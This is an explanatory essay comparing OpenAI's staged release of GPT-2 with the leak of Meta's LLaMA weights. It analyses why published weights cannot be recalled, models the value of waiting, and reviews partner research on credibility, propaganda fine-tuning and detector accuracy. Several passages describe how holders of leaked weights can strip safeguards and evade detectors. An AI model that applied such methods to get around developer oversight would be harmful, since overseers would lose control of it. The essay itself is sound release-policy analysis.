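# GPT-2's staged release and the LLaMA weight leak: what each showed about undoing a model release

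## The two models and what happened to them

GPT-2 and LLaMA are language models, programs that write text, and both developers tried to limit who could have a copy. OpenAI, an American AI developer, announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version for fear of misuse, then chose to publish it nine months later. Meta, the parent company of Facebook, announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered it to researchers who applied for it. Within about a week, someone had put it on a public file-sharing network without Meta's approval, and anyone could download it.

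### Language models and their weights

Given some text, a language model estimates which word is likely to come next. To write, it adds a likely word and repeats the process with the longer text. (In practice, it predicts "tokens", which are words or pieces of words.) Meta described LLaMA the same way in its announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023).

Training works on the same principle. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text and, at each point, adjusts it to give a higher probability to the word that came next, given all the words before it. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the OpenAI post that introduced GPT-2, explained that this can teach a model many tasks, because text from the web is so varied that it happens to contain examples of them. For instance, a model can learn about translation by predicting the words on a page that prints a French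 sentence beside its English translation.

Training adjusts a model's weights, also called parameters, which are numbers. The finished model consists of a file of these numbers plus a fairly short program that does the arithmetic. The smallest LLaMA has 6.7 billion weights. At two bytes each, a common way of storing them, they take up about 13 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Making such a file takes far more computing than using it. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) report in *LLaMA*, the paper that describes the model, that training the largest version took about 21 days on 2,048 specialised processors, or roughly a million processor-hours. Once trained, the second-smallest version ran on a single processor of an older type. Anyone who obtains the weights gets the product of the training without paying for it. Both companies guarded the weights but published code for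 running them. OpenAI released its sampling code on the day it announced GPT-2, and Meta published its own code for LLaMA.

Anyone who has the weights can also change the model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset to change what it does or how it does it. In a harmless early example, OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon product reviews so that it could write reviews based on settings such as the star rating. Fine-tuning often takes much less data and computing power than training a comparable model from scratch, so people who could never have trained the original can still modify it.

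### Ways of giving access

With hosted access, a developer keeps a model on its own servers and lets other people send it requests. Users see the model's output but never get the weights, and the developer can refuse a request, change the model or shut down the service. *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a Vice news report on the LLaMA leak, described this as the usual practice of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with their newest models at the time. The public used those models through a consumer product or an API, which lets one program send requests to another.

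Under gated access, the developer gives copies of the weights only to applicants it has approved, under licence terms. The developer has an agreement with each holder, but it cannot disable the file on the holder's machine. An open-weight release drops the approval step. The developer puts the weights where anyone can download them, with or without the training data and code.

People used these words loosely in both years. Meta wrote that it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA in the same post that told readers to apply for access. *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, a report in the British trade publication Computing, called the model an open-source package that people could request. By the definitions above, Meta planned gated access.

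Staged release is OpenAI's term for how it released GPT-2. The developer publishes a family of models one after another, or widens access to a single model in steps, and leaves time between steps to study what happens. A leak occurs when someone distributes a model's weights without the developer's permission. It differs from replication, in which another group trains a model of similar ability from scratch.

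### GPT-2

GPT-2 was the successor to OpenAI's GPT, with more than ten times as many parameters and more than ten times as much training text. The full version has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on about 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, using only pages that had been linked on the discussion site Reddit, where the link had earned at least three points from other users. OpenAI treated those points as a rough sign that people had found the page worth reading.

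GPT-2's results were striking for early 2019. It could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%, against a previous record of 63.7% and a human score above 92%. But it was unreliable. OpenAI reported that a good sample took a few tries, and that on topics common in the training text, such as Brexit, about half the attempts were reasonable. The model also repeated itself and sometimes described fires burning under water.

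OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes. In its first posts, it listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but from August 2019 it listed the same models at 124, 355 and 774 million. Only the later figures appear below.

### LLaMA

LLaMA also came in four sizes, which Meta rounded to 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Even the smallest is more than four times as large as the full GPT-2, and the largest is more than forty times as large. Meta trained the two smaller versions on a trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. Two-thirds of the training data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from a second collection of web text, computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and a network of question-and-answer sites. Touvron and colleagues used only publicly available data so that the work would be compatible with open-sourcing.

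Earlier research had suggested how large a model to build, and how much text to train it on, for a fixed training budget. Touvron and colleagues cared more about the cost of running a model afterwards, so they trained fairly small models on far more text than was usual. By their measurements, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA beat GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2, on most benchmarks. The largest version was competitive with the best models that DeepMind and Google had described, though it trailed them by a few percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice examination. Meta's stated purpose was to help researchers who lacked large computing facilities, but the low running cost also made a copy useful to anyone else without a data centre.

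LLaMA was a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose base for others to adapt, and Meta presented its suitability for fine-tuning as one of its attractions. (The spelling with the extra capitals belongs to this first family of February 2023. "Llama" is the whole series, including the later versions.)

### The two episodes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published only the smallest version, with a technical paper. It withheld the training data, the training code and the larger models' weights, citing the risk of misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. In May it released the second size and named the approach "staged release". In August it released the third size with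 its six-month follow-up. By then it was working with four research organisations on how people might misuse the models and how to detect their output. It released the full version on 5 November, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) confirms. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the release, gave "minimal evidence of misuse so far" as one reason for going ahead.

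Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights under a non-commercial research licence and said it would decide case by case on applicants from universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories. On 3 March, about a week after applications opened, a torrent of the model was circulating from 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of it to one another. Analytics India Magazine put the original post on Thursday evening, Indian time, which would make it 2 March, but most accounts give the 3rd. Meta sent its first takedown requests on 6 March. One went to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, whose staff notice *Legal issue(s)*, posted by osanseviero, passed on Meta's claim of "unauthorized distribution". When Vice asked about the leak, Meta did not deny it and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.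 By 8 March, Fortune (2023) was reporting that anyone could download the model, tamper with it and deploy it.

| Date | Event | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases the 124-million version | Anyone, for the smallest model only |
| May 2019 | OpenAI releases the 355-million version | Anyone, for the two smaller models |
| August 2019 | OpenAI releases the 774-million version | Anyone, for all but the largest model |
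| 5 November 2019 | OpenAI releases the 1.5-billion version | Anyone, for the whole family |
| 24 February 2023 | Meta announces LLaMA | Applicants whom Meta approves |
| 3 March 2023 | A public torrent of LLaMA circulates | Anyone who finds the torrent |
| 6 March 2023 | Meta sends its first takedown requests | Anyone who finds a surviving copy |

OpenAI held GPT-2 back and then chose to publish it, while Meta chose to share LLaMA with a limited group and lost control of it. OpenAI also gave outside partners access to its two largest models from May 2019, before the public had them. According to Solaiman and colleagues, some partners signed a non-commercial agreement and received the model, some drew samples through a secure interface, and an arrangement could combine the two. This amounted to gated and hosted access on a small scale, inside a staged release. Meta's gated release was meant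 for many more people, in several kinds of institution around the world.

The two cases were also four years apart, LLaMA was much more capable than GPT-2, and by 2023 far more people knew how to use model weights. The cases are natural experiments, so nobody controlled these conditions.

### Three questions

Meta's takedown requests were a recall, meaning an attempt to remove copies already in circulation. OpenAI never attempted one with GPT-2, and left each model public after releasing it. The GPT-2 episode is therefore only indirect evidence about whether a developer can undo a release. OpenAI acted as though publication were final, and so delayed it.

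A developer that withholds a model can still decide to release it later, as OpenAI did when it withheld the full GPT-2 model in February and published it in November. It loses control of that decision if another group trains an equivalent model or someone passes on a copy, whether or not it has learned what it wanted to learn by waiting. OpenAI acknowledged in its first post that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce its results. It claimed only that its strategy would limit how many organisations might do so at first and would give people more time for discussion. Meta gave LLaMA to approved applicants and could in principle have approved more or fewer as it went along, but it lost that choice in a week when the weights leaked. The conditions that keep caution reversible are therefore a separate matter from whether anyone can undo a release.

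Diffusion is the spread of a model, or of its abilities, to more holders by copying, replication or adaptation. Release norms are the shared expectations and written guidelines about what a developer should publish, to whom and when. The norms at the time might have treated diffusion as a normal consequence of release and planned for it, or they might have assumed that a model would stay with its intended recipients.

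Two United States senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta on 6 June 2023 about "the realistic potential for broad distribution, even if unauthorized", and asked how it had assessed the risk before releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse. Senator Hawley's office published the letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The senators were accusing Meta as much as questioning it, and they wrote three months after the leak, when the potential for broad distribution was easy to see. One can ask the same questions of OpenAI in 2019, and of the wider field, since both companies wrote in their announcements that the AI community still had to work out its guidelines.

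## Why published weights cannot be called back, and what waiting is worth

### How copies get out of reach

At 100 megabits a second, an ordinary speed for a home connection, the weights of the smallest LLaMA model, 13 gigabytes in all, take less than twenty minutes to download. The copy is identical to the original and does not wear out. Anyone who passes it on still has their own, so every holder can become a source for others, and the number of copies can grow without the developer doing anything more.

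The developer does not know where most of these copies are. It can count downloads from its own site, but a downloader can then copy the file to any laptop, server or drive and rename it. A car maker can recall faulty cars by writing to the registered owners, most of whom want the repair. Nobody keeps such a register for weights, and someone who wants a model for fraud has no reason to give it up. Even if a holder agrees to delete the file, the developer cannot check whether they kept another copy.

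Each copy also runs without any contact with the developer. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, distinguish three places where people run published weights: their own machines, general cloud services, and companies that specialise in hosting models. By default the developer sees none of this use. A specialised host knows which models it is running, so the developer might arrange some monitoring with it, but there is no such intermediary when someone runs the model on a laptop.

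### What the developer loses with each copy

A developer that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, revoke a user's access, update the safeguards and shut the model down. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists these four powers and treats the public release of weights as the point where the developer loses them.

A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use and revoke access. If one account requests ten thousand product reviews in a night, the developer can notice, investigate and close the account. If someone generates the same reviews on their own computer, the developer learns of it only when the reviews turn up somewhere, and perhaps not even then. A company that has handed over weights can end the licence and perhaps sue, but the recipient can still run the model.

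Updates matter because developers often discover flaws after release. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, points out that a host can send a fix to every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. Businesses that have built products on the old version inherit its flaws until they switch, and a user who likes a flaw can keep using the old version. A developer that wants to shut the model down can delete its own copy and stop offering downloads, but that doesn't affect the copies other people have already downloaded.

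*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) gives a longer list of the powers a developer loses when it hands over a model's weights, including the power to limit how fast a user can send requests, but adds that the developer loses them only "with respect to that copy". A company that gives its weights to one partner and hosts the model for everyone else keeps full control over everyone else's use, but has only a promise from the partner. The partner can make more copies, and anyone who gets one can fine-tune it, strip out its safeguards, combine it with other models and pass on the result, all without the developer's knowledge. The model in circulation may therefore no longer be the one the developer tested.

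### A choice that works in one direction

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but it cannot undo a release. Bengio and colleagues write, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." They accept that removing a model from hosting sites is a real obstacle to casual misusers, but a determined person can still get a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere.

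Closed models have irreversible effects too, because shutting down a hosted model stops further use but does not undo what people have already done with it. Reversibility is also a matter of degree, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues, and depends partly on whether the effects of an action would fade by themselves. Copies of a model may survive for decades, but if newer models make it uninteresting to everyone, including criminals, most of the consequences of its release will not be permanent.

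Permanence also helps research. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers of closed models regularly retire them, which makes it impossible for other scientists to repeat experiments that relied on them. A developer cannot withdraw a published model from anyone, whether spammers or researchers, so scientists can still repeat experiments that used it.

Still, the asymmetry gives a developer that is unsure about a model some reason to hold it back. The developer can end a mistaken delay by publishing, with only the losses from the delay itself, but it cannot undo a mistaken release. The strength of this reason depends on what the developer can expect to learn by waiting and on what might happen in the meantime.

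### Option value

Economists studied this kind of choice in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental damage reduces its net benefits in certain important cases, so an efficient policy will generally restrict such activity somewhat. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, discussed a ring motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. He argued that planners who replace an uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible course too often, even if they are neutral about risk, meaning that they value a gamble at its average payoff.

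*Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, gives the example of a forest that people can preserve or turn into farmland. They know what the farmland will yield but not what the forest is worth, because it may or may not contain valuable genetic information. Preserving the forest for good yields 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not, while waiting one period and then clearing it yields 140. Someone who waits to find out which kind of forest it is before deciding therefore gets 320 or 140, instead of the 320 or 60 from committing to preservation today. With these figures, waiting also has a higher expected value than clearing the forest at once.

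Option value is the expected gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists use the term in more than one way, and the OECD follows Arrow and Fisher's tradition in calling the value of the information "quasi-option value". Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes this from the net value of waiting, which is common in the study of investment. The difference matters for a developer because what it learns during a delay may be valuable and still not make up for what is lost by waiting.

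Publishing weights corresponds to clearing the forest. The argument for waiting then depends on three conditions: the developer is uncertain about the harm, it cannot reverse the release, and it will learn something relevant by waiting. Without the last condition, the OECD says, delay gains nothing. A company that withholds a model for a year and studies nothing gains little from the delay, unless other people's research or events inform it.

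Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain when the 1974 result applies. It holds for all-or-nothing decisions, even when waiting has a cost. The prospect of learning more favours the flexible option, though a high enough cost can outweigh it. Later economists doubted that the effect was common where people choose an amount, such as how much to invest, and where benefits do not rise in proportion. Narain and colleagues argue that it holds widely there too, apart from a few special cases. Publishing a particular file is all or nothing, so the 1974 result fits it well. A staged release is closer to choosing an amount, because the developer decides how large a version to release first.

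A more awkward difficulty is that waiting may not produce the information needed. In the forest example, information arrives as time passes. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the opposite case, in which a decision maker learns only by making an irreversible commitment, and shows that the reason for waiting can then disappear. His example is the release of genetically modified organisms. Something similar may be true of language models, if the only way to find out what the public will do with one is to release it. Staged release is a partial answer. The developer first releases a weaker version, which is a smaller irreversible commitment, and hopes to learn from it what would happen with a stronger one. This works only to the extent that people would use both versions in the same way.

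### A worked illustration

The following model is a deliberately simple illustration, with invented numbers. A developer has finished a model and can publish it now or wait.

Suppose that publication is harmful with probability p, and that a harmful release causes a loss L. L is the harm minus any good the release does, and it counts only marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what people could already do with other tools. Waiting causes a loss c. If the model is harmful, the developer discovers this during the wait with probability q and then withholds the model. But with probability r someone replicates or leaks the model, and the harm happens anyway.

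The expected loss from publishing now is pL. Waiting prevents that loss only if the model is harmful, the developer discovers it and nobody overtakes the developer, which together have probability pq(1 − r). The developer pays c in every case. Waiting therefore beats immediate release by

pLq(1 − r) − c

In Traeger's terms, the first part is roughly the value of learning, and the whole expression is the net value of waiting.

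Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being harmful, and publishing a harmful model causes a loss of 100. The expected loss from publishing now is 10. If waiting lets the developer detect half of all harmful models before release, it could reduce that loss by 5, provided nobody else can release a similar model. The chance that someone else will release one first makes the reduction smaller.

| Chance of being overtaken (r) | Expected loss avoided | Cost of waiting (c) | Net gain from waiting |
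|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

So with these numbers, waiting is worthwhile as long as r is below 0.6. The investigation also has to be good enough, since at r = 0.4 waiting is worthwhile only if the developer would detect more than a third of harmful models.

Waiting can be the best choice even when publishing at once is better than never publishing. Suppose publishing a safe model is worth 20. Publishing at once is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 on average, so a developer that compared only "publish now" with "never publish" would publish. But at r = 0.4 waiting is worth 9. The developer ignored the option to wait, which is the mistake Henry warned about.

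The result depends on strong assumptions, including that the developer never withholds a safe model by mistake. Suppose instead that it wrongly withholds one in ten safe models, and that the world loses the 20 unless someone else releases an equivalent. At r = 0.4, the average loss from these errors is 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 × 0.6 = 1.08, slightly more than the whole gain from waiting. Even a modest rate of false alarms can cancel the gain because most models in the example are safe.

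The formula also treats the events as independent. But a model with dangerous abilities may be the one that rivals most want to reproduce and outsiders most want to leak. If so, r is higher in the cases where detection would have helped, and using an average r overstates the value of waiting.

A further assumption is that the harm is the same no matter who releases the model or when. A replica might be weaker than the original and do less damage, or it might come from a less careful group and do more. If a rival publishes an equivalent model two years later, withholding has only delayed the harm, though two years may be enough to build detectors or warn likely victims. A developer that plans to withhold a harmful model permanently should therefore account for the chance that someone else releases an equivalent after the initial wait, as well as during it.

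A longer wait tends to raise q, r and c. Suppose a second, similar period in which the developer would detect half of the harmful models it had missed, the chance of being overtaken is again 0.4, and waiting adds another 2 to c. Over both periods, q is 0.75, r is 0.64 and c is 4, so the result is 10 × 0.75 × 0.36 − 4 = −1.3. Waiting one period gained 1, but committing to two loses 1.3. Staged release has an advantage here because the developer can decide again after each stage and stop waiting when further delay no longer looks worthwhile.

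OpenAI's nine-month staged release of GPT-2 offers some evidence about q, the LLaMA leak and the replications of GPT-2 offer some about r, and the record of misuse after both releases bears on L. None of this evidence gives an exact value to put into the formula.

### When many people hold the same model

The chance of being overtaken depends on how many others could release the model or one like it. Suppose that n holders act independently and that each of them releases it with probability e. The chance that all of them refrain is (1 − e) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one release is

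1 − (1 − e)^n

If each holder has a 1% chance of releasing the model, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten holders, about 63% with a hundred, and more than 99% with five hundred. A holder can be a person whom the developer has approved under gated access, who might leak their copy, or a laboratory that has trained an equivalent model, which it might publish.

In the earlier example, waiting stopped being worthwhile at r = 0.6. With e at 1%, about 91 holders are enough to reach that point, and with e at 10%, nine are enough. A developer could choose its applicants very carefully and still lose the benefit of withholding by approving too many of them.

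Real holders differ, and their decisions are connected. A few may be far more willing to release the weights than the rest, and the chance of a release is at least as high as the chance that the most willing holder releases them, however cautious the others are. If the holders share a professional norm against leaking, they may mostly hold back together or release together, which makes at least one release less likely than the formula implies for the same average e. But adding a holder never lowers the risk unless it changes how the others behave.

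### What delay costs

Supporters of open release can object that this treats delay as the safe default. Delay also causes losses, some as irreversible as a leak. Kapoor and colleagues describe the benefits that broad access to weights can bring. Researchers need weights for several kinds of work on security, safety and how models function internally. Some need models without safety filters, for instance to simulate online behavior that includes abuse. Open weights also let small companies compete, let outsiders examine a model for faults, and spread the power to decide what a model should and should not do, which a developer keeps for itself while it waits.

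Some of these losses are only delays. A research project that starts in November instead of February may reach the same result nine months late. Other losses are lasting, because by then a student may have moved to a different field, or a company that had a market to itself may have become hard to displace. The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that delay often reduces the benefits of an action gradually and sometimes means missing the opportunity altogether. The OECD chapter describes the same problem in climate policy, where spending on emissions controls is irreversible, but so is the warming that continues while governments wait for better science.

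The formula doesn't need to change to meet this objection, because all of these losses belong in c. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes precaution against irreversible harm as paying a premium to stay flexible while new information comes in. In the illustration, c is that premium, and it may be too high. With r at 0.4, raising c from 2 to 3 removes the gain from waiting. If c exceeds 5, waiting is a net loss even when there is no chance of being overtaken.

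The loss from delay, c, is hard to estimate because concentrated power and research that did not take place have no market price. The harm from release is almost as hard to estimate, since Kapoor and colleagues found that existing studies did not clearly establish the marginal risk of open models for most kinds of misuse. Two people can therefore accept that a release is irreversible, use the same formula and still disagree about a particular model, because one fears what strangers will do with it and the other fears what a few companies will do if only they have it. How much their disagreement about c matters depends on r, the chance of being overtaken. Immediate release becomes the better choice when c is above 3 if r = 0.4, and when c is above 1 if r = 0.8.

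## How GPT-2's staged release worked and what the waiting taught

### A plan made along the way

When OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 in February 2019, it promised to discuss the decision again in six months, but it did not describe a series of releases or say whether it would publish a larger model. The term "staged release" dates from May, when OpenAI published the second model and added an update to its February post.

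OpenAI announced no plan for a staged release of GPT-2 before May 2019, though by November it was referring to its "original staged release plan". MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that OpenAI had "revised its stance" in May. Shevlane writes in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI laboratories share their research, that the February decision at first looked like a "partial release". OpenAI also did not fix the length of the stages beforehand, although a later paper on release methods, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), describes staged release as taking place over a predetermined period.

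Shevlane interviewed OpenAI staff about how they reached the decision. They had been trying out the model since 2018 and grew more worried as its samples improved with training. Some people urged them not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the end of the year, a senior staff member whom Shevlane calls Cameron used the model at an airport to generate false news about Theresa May and Brexit, then posted the results for colleagues, who were alarmed.

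OpenAI withheld the model partly for fear of misuse, but Cameron said that doing so was also "a symbolic thing", a way to start changing publication habits before more powerful models made the change urgent. Then, in January 2019, Google researchers published a post about a related design and listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. Cameron and others at OpenAI concluded that other laboratories were close behind and that OpenAI should try to frame the discussion first.

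These motives call for different tests of success. If OpenAI meant to protect the public from GPT-2, the wait had to be able to show that the model was too dangerous to publish, and OpenAI had to be willing to act on that finding. If OpenAI meant to practise for later models, the wait could succeed even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

In May OpenAI judged that the 355-million-parameter model carried more risk of misuse than the smallest model but much less than the full one, and that many groups could already train something like it. It also considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size, how much human effort this took, how people were using the model already published, and the demand for good uses. It did not say how much weight it gave each factor, and it remained unsure about some of them.

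OpenAI kept almost no control over the models it published. Shevlane notes that the company used a standard open-source licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the software. It also asked people to use GPT-2 responsibly and label its output, but he knew of no attempt to enforce this request.

### The research partners

Four institutions studied the models in partnership with OpenAI. Cornell University examined whether people believed the text the models generated, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how terrorists and extremists might use it. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked on text from a model fine-tuned on a specialised subject.

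Solaiman and colleagues published a summary of the legal agreement between OpenAI and its partners. Partners could use the model only for approved research and could not share it. They had to report on their work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Partners' liability was unlimited, while OpenAI's was tightly limited. The agreements took a long time to negotiate, and OpenAI concluded that no standard arrangement would suit every partner.

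A small group of partners kept the risk of a leak low. By the formula for many holders, four partners who each had a 1% chance of releasing the weights would create a total risk of about 4%. But a small group can run fewer studies. Rowan Zellers led the work on Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 but trained to write news articles. He told Shevlane that withholding such models was the biggest danger, because researchers could not then prepare defences. Zellers and his colleagues also held back their largest model from the public, but he gave the weights to researchers who emailed him, after doing little more than searching for their names online. Shevlane concludes that OpenAI chose to limit the model's spread when this conflicted with giving researchers access.

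Another difficulty is that OpenAI chose who tested its own product. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. There is no sign that OpenAI suppressed anything its partners found, and it printed Middlebury's unwelcome results in its own report. But outsiders could not use the full model for research that OpenAI had not approved.

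### Whether readers believed the text

For the first Cornell results, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave each of the three larger models the opening of a real New York Times article, generated 20 continuations per model, and picked out the three or four most readable. Readers judged the selected stories credible about 66% of the time for the 355-million-parameter model and around 75% for the two largest models, which was statistically similar to genuine articles. Quality still varied, and one story from the 774-million-parameter model scored higher than both the real article and the full model's stories.

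Selecting stories by hand is realistic, because a propagandist can throw away the bad attempts. But it hides how often each model fails, which makes the models harder to compare. Kreps and McCain therefore used unselected stories in a second study. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, all from the first sentence of a Times report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray material such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online each read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

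The average credibility score was 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. Only the first increase was statistically significant. OpenAI wrote in November that these results made it more inclined to publish the full model, because the gain in credibility over the model already available seemed small.

The difference was not statistically significant but may still be real, and Kreps and McCain expected it to become significant with more respondents. The full model also got slightly more top scores, with 19 readers out of 200 giving it full marks, against 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. Top scores matter if people publish only their best samples, though a gap of five readers could easily be chance.

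The study had other limits. The models generated every story from the same sentence on one subject. The researchers surveyed readers of one model at a time, so changes in the news could have affected the comparison between models. Nobody rated a genuine article, so the scores don't measure how close GPT-2 came to real journalism. Many respondents complained that they could not follow the story's logic, but none of them suggested that a human had not written it.

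The results also reflected worse on the August release than on the November one. About three-quarters of the total rise in credibility came between the 355-million and 774-million models, and OpenAI had already published the larger one when the second study appeared in October. The earlier study had suggested the same. OpenAI released the 774-million model even though it wrote in the accompanying August post that research of this kind made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

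### Extremist propaganda

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie at Middlebury's centre on terrorism and extremism tested whether fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce propaganda. They collected white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writings and fine-tuned a separate model on each set. They generated about 50 texts from each model with a fixed prompt, along with several dozen unprompted ones.

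The models quickly learned the vocabulary of their sources. When the researchers ran programs that grouped texts by topic, the output separated fairly clearly along ideological lines. It was sometimes incoherent, especially where a source described an opponent's view in order to attack it. These results were evidence that the models could be adapted, but the study had not yet measured whether the texts would persuade anyone, or whether extremists would bother to use a model when they already had writers. The researchers planned a survey to test whether experts and ordinary readers could tell the texts from real propaganda.

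In August OpenAI had said that a partner's findings might change its plan to publish the full model. One partner's study found that people could adapt GPT-2 for propaganda, and OpenAI published the full model the following month. The decision was not necessarily inconsistent, because anyone could already fine-tune the three smaller models. The added risk depended on how much more useful the full model would be to extremists, and the study did not compare model sizes in a way that could settle this.

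### Detection

If websites could reliably recognise GPT-2's writing, publishing the model would matter less. OpenAI first tried a simple program that classified text by how often single words and pairs of words appeared. Half the test samples came from GPT-2 and half from people, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The program classified 88% of samples correctly when the GPT-2 text came from the smallest model, but only 74% when it came from the largest. It did better when the model picked each word from only the 40 most likely options, which makes the writing more predictable.

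By November OpenAI had built a much stronger detector by fine-tuning another language model, RoBERTa, on GPT-2's output and ordinary web text. The detector identified about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI did not consider this good enough to use alone. In August it had written that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

For example, suppose one post in a thousand on a website comes from a language model, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both human and machine writing. In a million posts, it will catch 950 of the 1,000 machine-written ones but also wrongly flag 49,950 human-written ones. Fewer than one in fifty flagged posts will be machine-written. At 99.99% accuracy, the detector will wrongly flag about 100 posts and correctly flag nearly 1,000.

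An adversary could also change the text. One of OpenAI's simpler detection methods was right 83% to 85% of the time on ordinary GPT-2 samples, but only 76% after researchers fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews. Grover's detector missed most of a small sample of the Middlebury team's propaganda. It was still somewhat useful because it almost never flagged human writing. If it flags even one or two posts in a hundred from a suspicious network of accounts, investigators have a reason to look further.

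OpenAI published its own detector with the full model and acknowledged that doing so would help people evade it. Solaiman and colleagues recommended combining detectors with human judgement and information about accounts, such as how quickly they post. Platforms already used such account signals against spam, and the signals do not depend on which model wrote the text.

### What a small model can teach about a large one

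Staged release assumes that experience with one model is a guide to the next. The detection research is a direct test of this, because OpenAI trained detectors on text from one size of GPT-2 and tried them on text from the others. The figures below, from Solaiman and colleagues, are for text produced by nucleus sampling, which draws each word from the most likely candidates and excludes the improbable ones.

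| Text used to train the detector | Accuracy on 124M text | Accuracy on 355M text | Accuracy on 774M text | Accuracy on 1.5B text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M model | 99.3% | 96.6% | 90.9% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B model | 96.9% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 96.0% |

The detector trained on the smallest model's text had an error rate of 0.7% on that text and 20.7% on the full model's text. The smallest model was released in February and the full model in November, so someone who had studied only the February release could have wrongly concluded that detection was nearly solved. The detector trained on the full model's text worked about equally well on all four sizes.

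This supports an objection from Vanya Cohen, who helped build a copy of GPT-2 at Brown University. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for recognising their own output. But a defender can train a detector on samples of a model's output without having the weights, which are needed to generate new text. In May OpenAI had published roughly 250,000 samples from each of the four models, including the two it was still withholding, at each of two settings.

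Samples are an imperfect substitute for a model because defenders could not use them to request text on a particular subject, fine-tune the withheld models as an attacker might, or try a new way of sampling words. The May samples included output with and without a limit on the number of candidate words, and OpenAI later found that detection accuracy depended heavily on the sampling method. Still, the samples taught outsiders some of what they needed to know about the full model before OpenAI gave up control of it.

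Other properties varied in how well they carried over from smaller models to larger ones. OpenAI tested for bias by examining at least 100 outputs per prompt, and found no significant difference between the two largest models in the associations they made with gender, race and religion. Both tended to describe criminals as men, for example. But when the prompt was in Bangla, the full model replied more often in Bangla or related languages, though often without forming real words. The credibility of the output rose clearly between the second and third sizes and barely between the third and fourth. Researchers could find out which of these patterns would hold only by testing the larger model as well.

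OpenAI could have made most of the measurements while keeping every model private, because it generated the stories for Cornell and ran the bias and detection tests itself. It needed to release the smaller models publicly to learn what people outside the laboratory would choose to do with them.

### Watching for misuse

Some of that evidence was encouraging. By August people were using GPT-2 to complete code, correct grammar, write poetry, and run games and chatbots. OpenAI took the variety of these uses as a sign that larger models would bring further benefits.

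To look for harmful uses, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It divided potential misusers into three tiers:

- people with little skill or money, acting from ideology or curiosity;
- people who could program well enough to build a tool such as a spam bot;
- well-funded and highly skilled groups, including those that work for governments.

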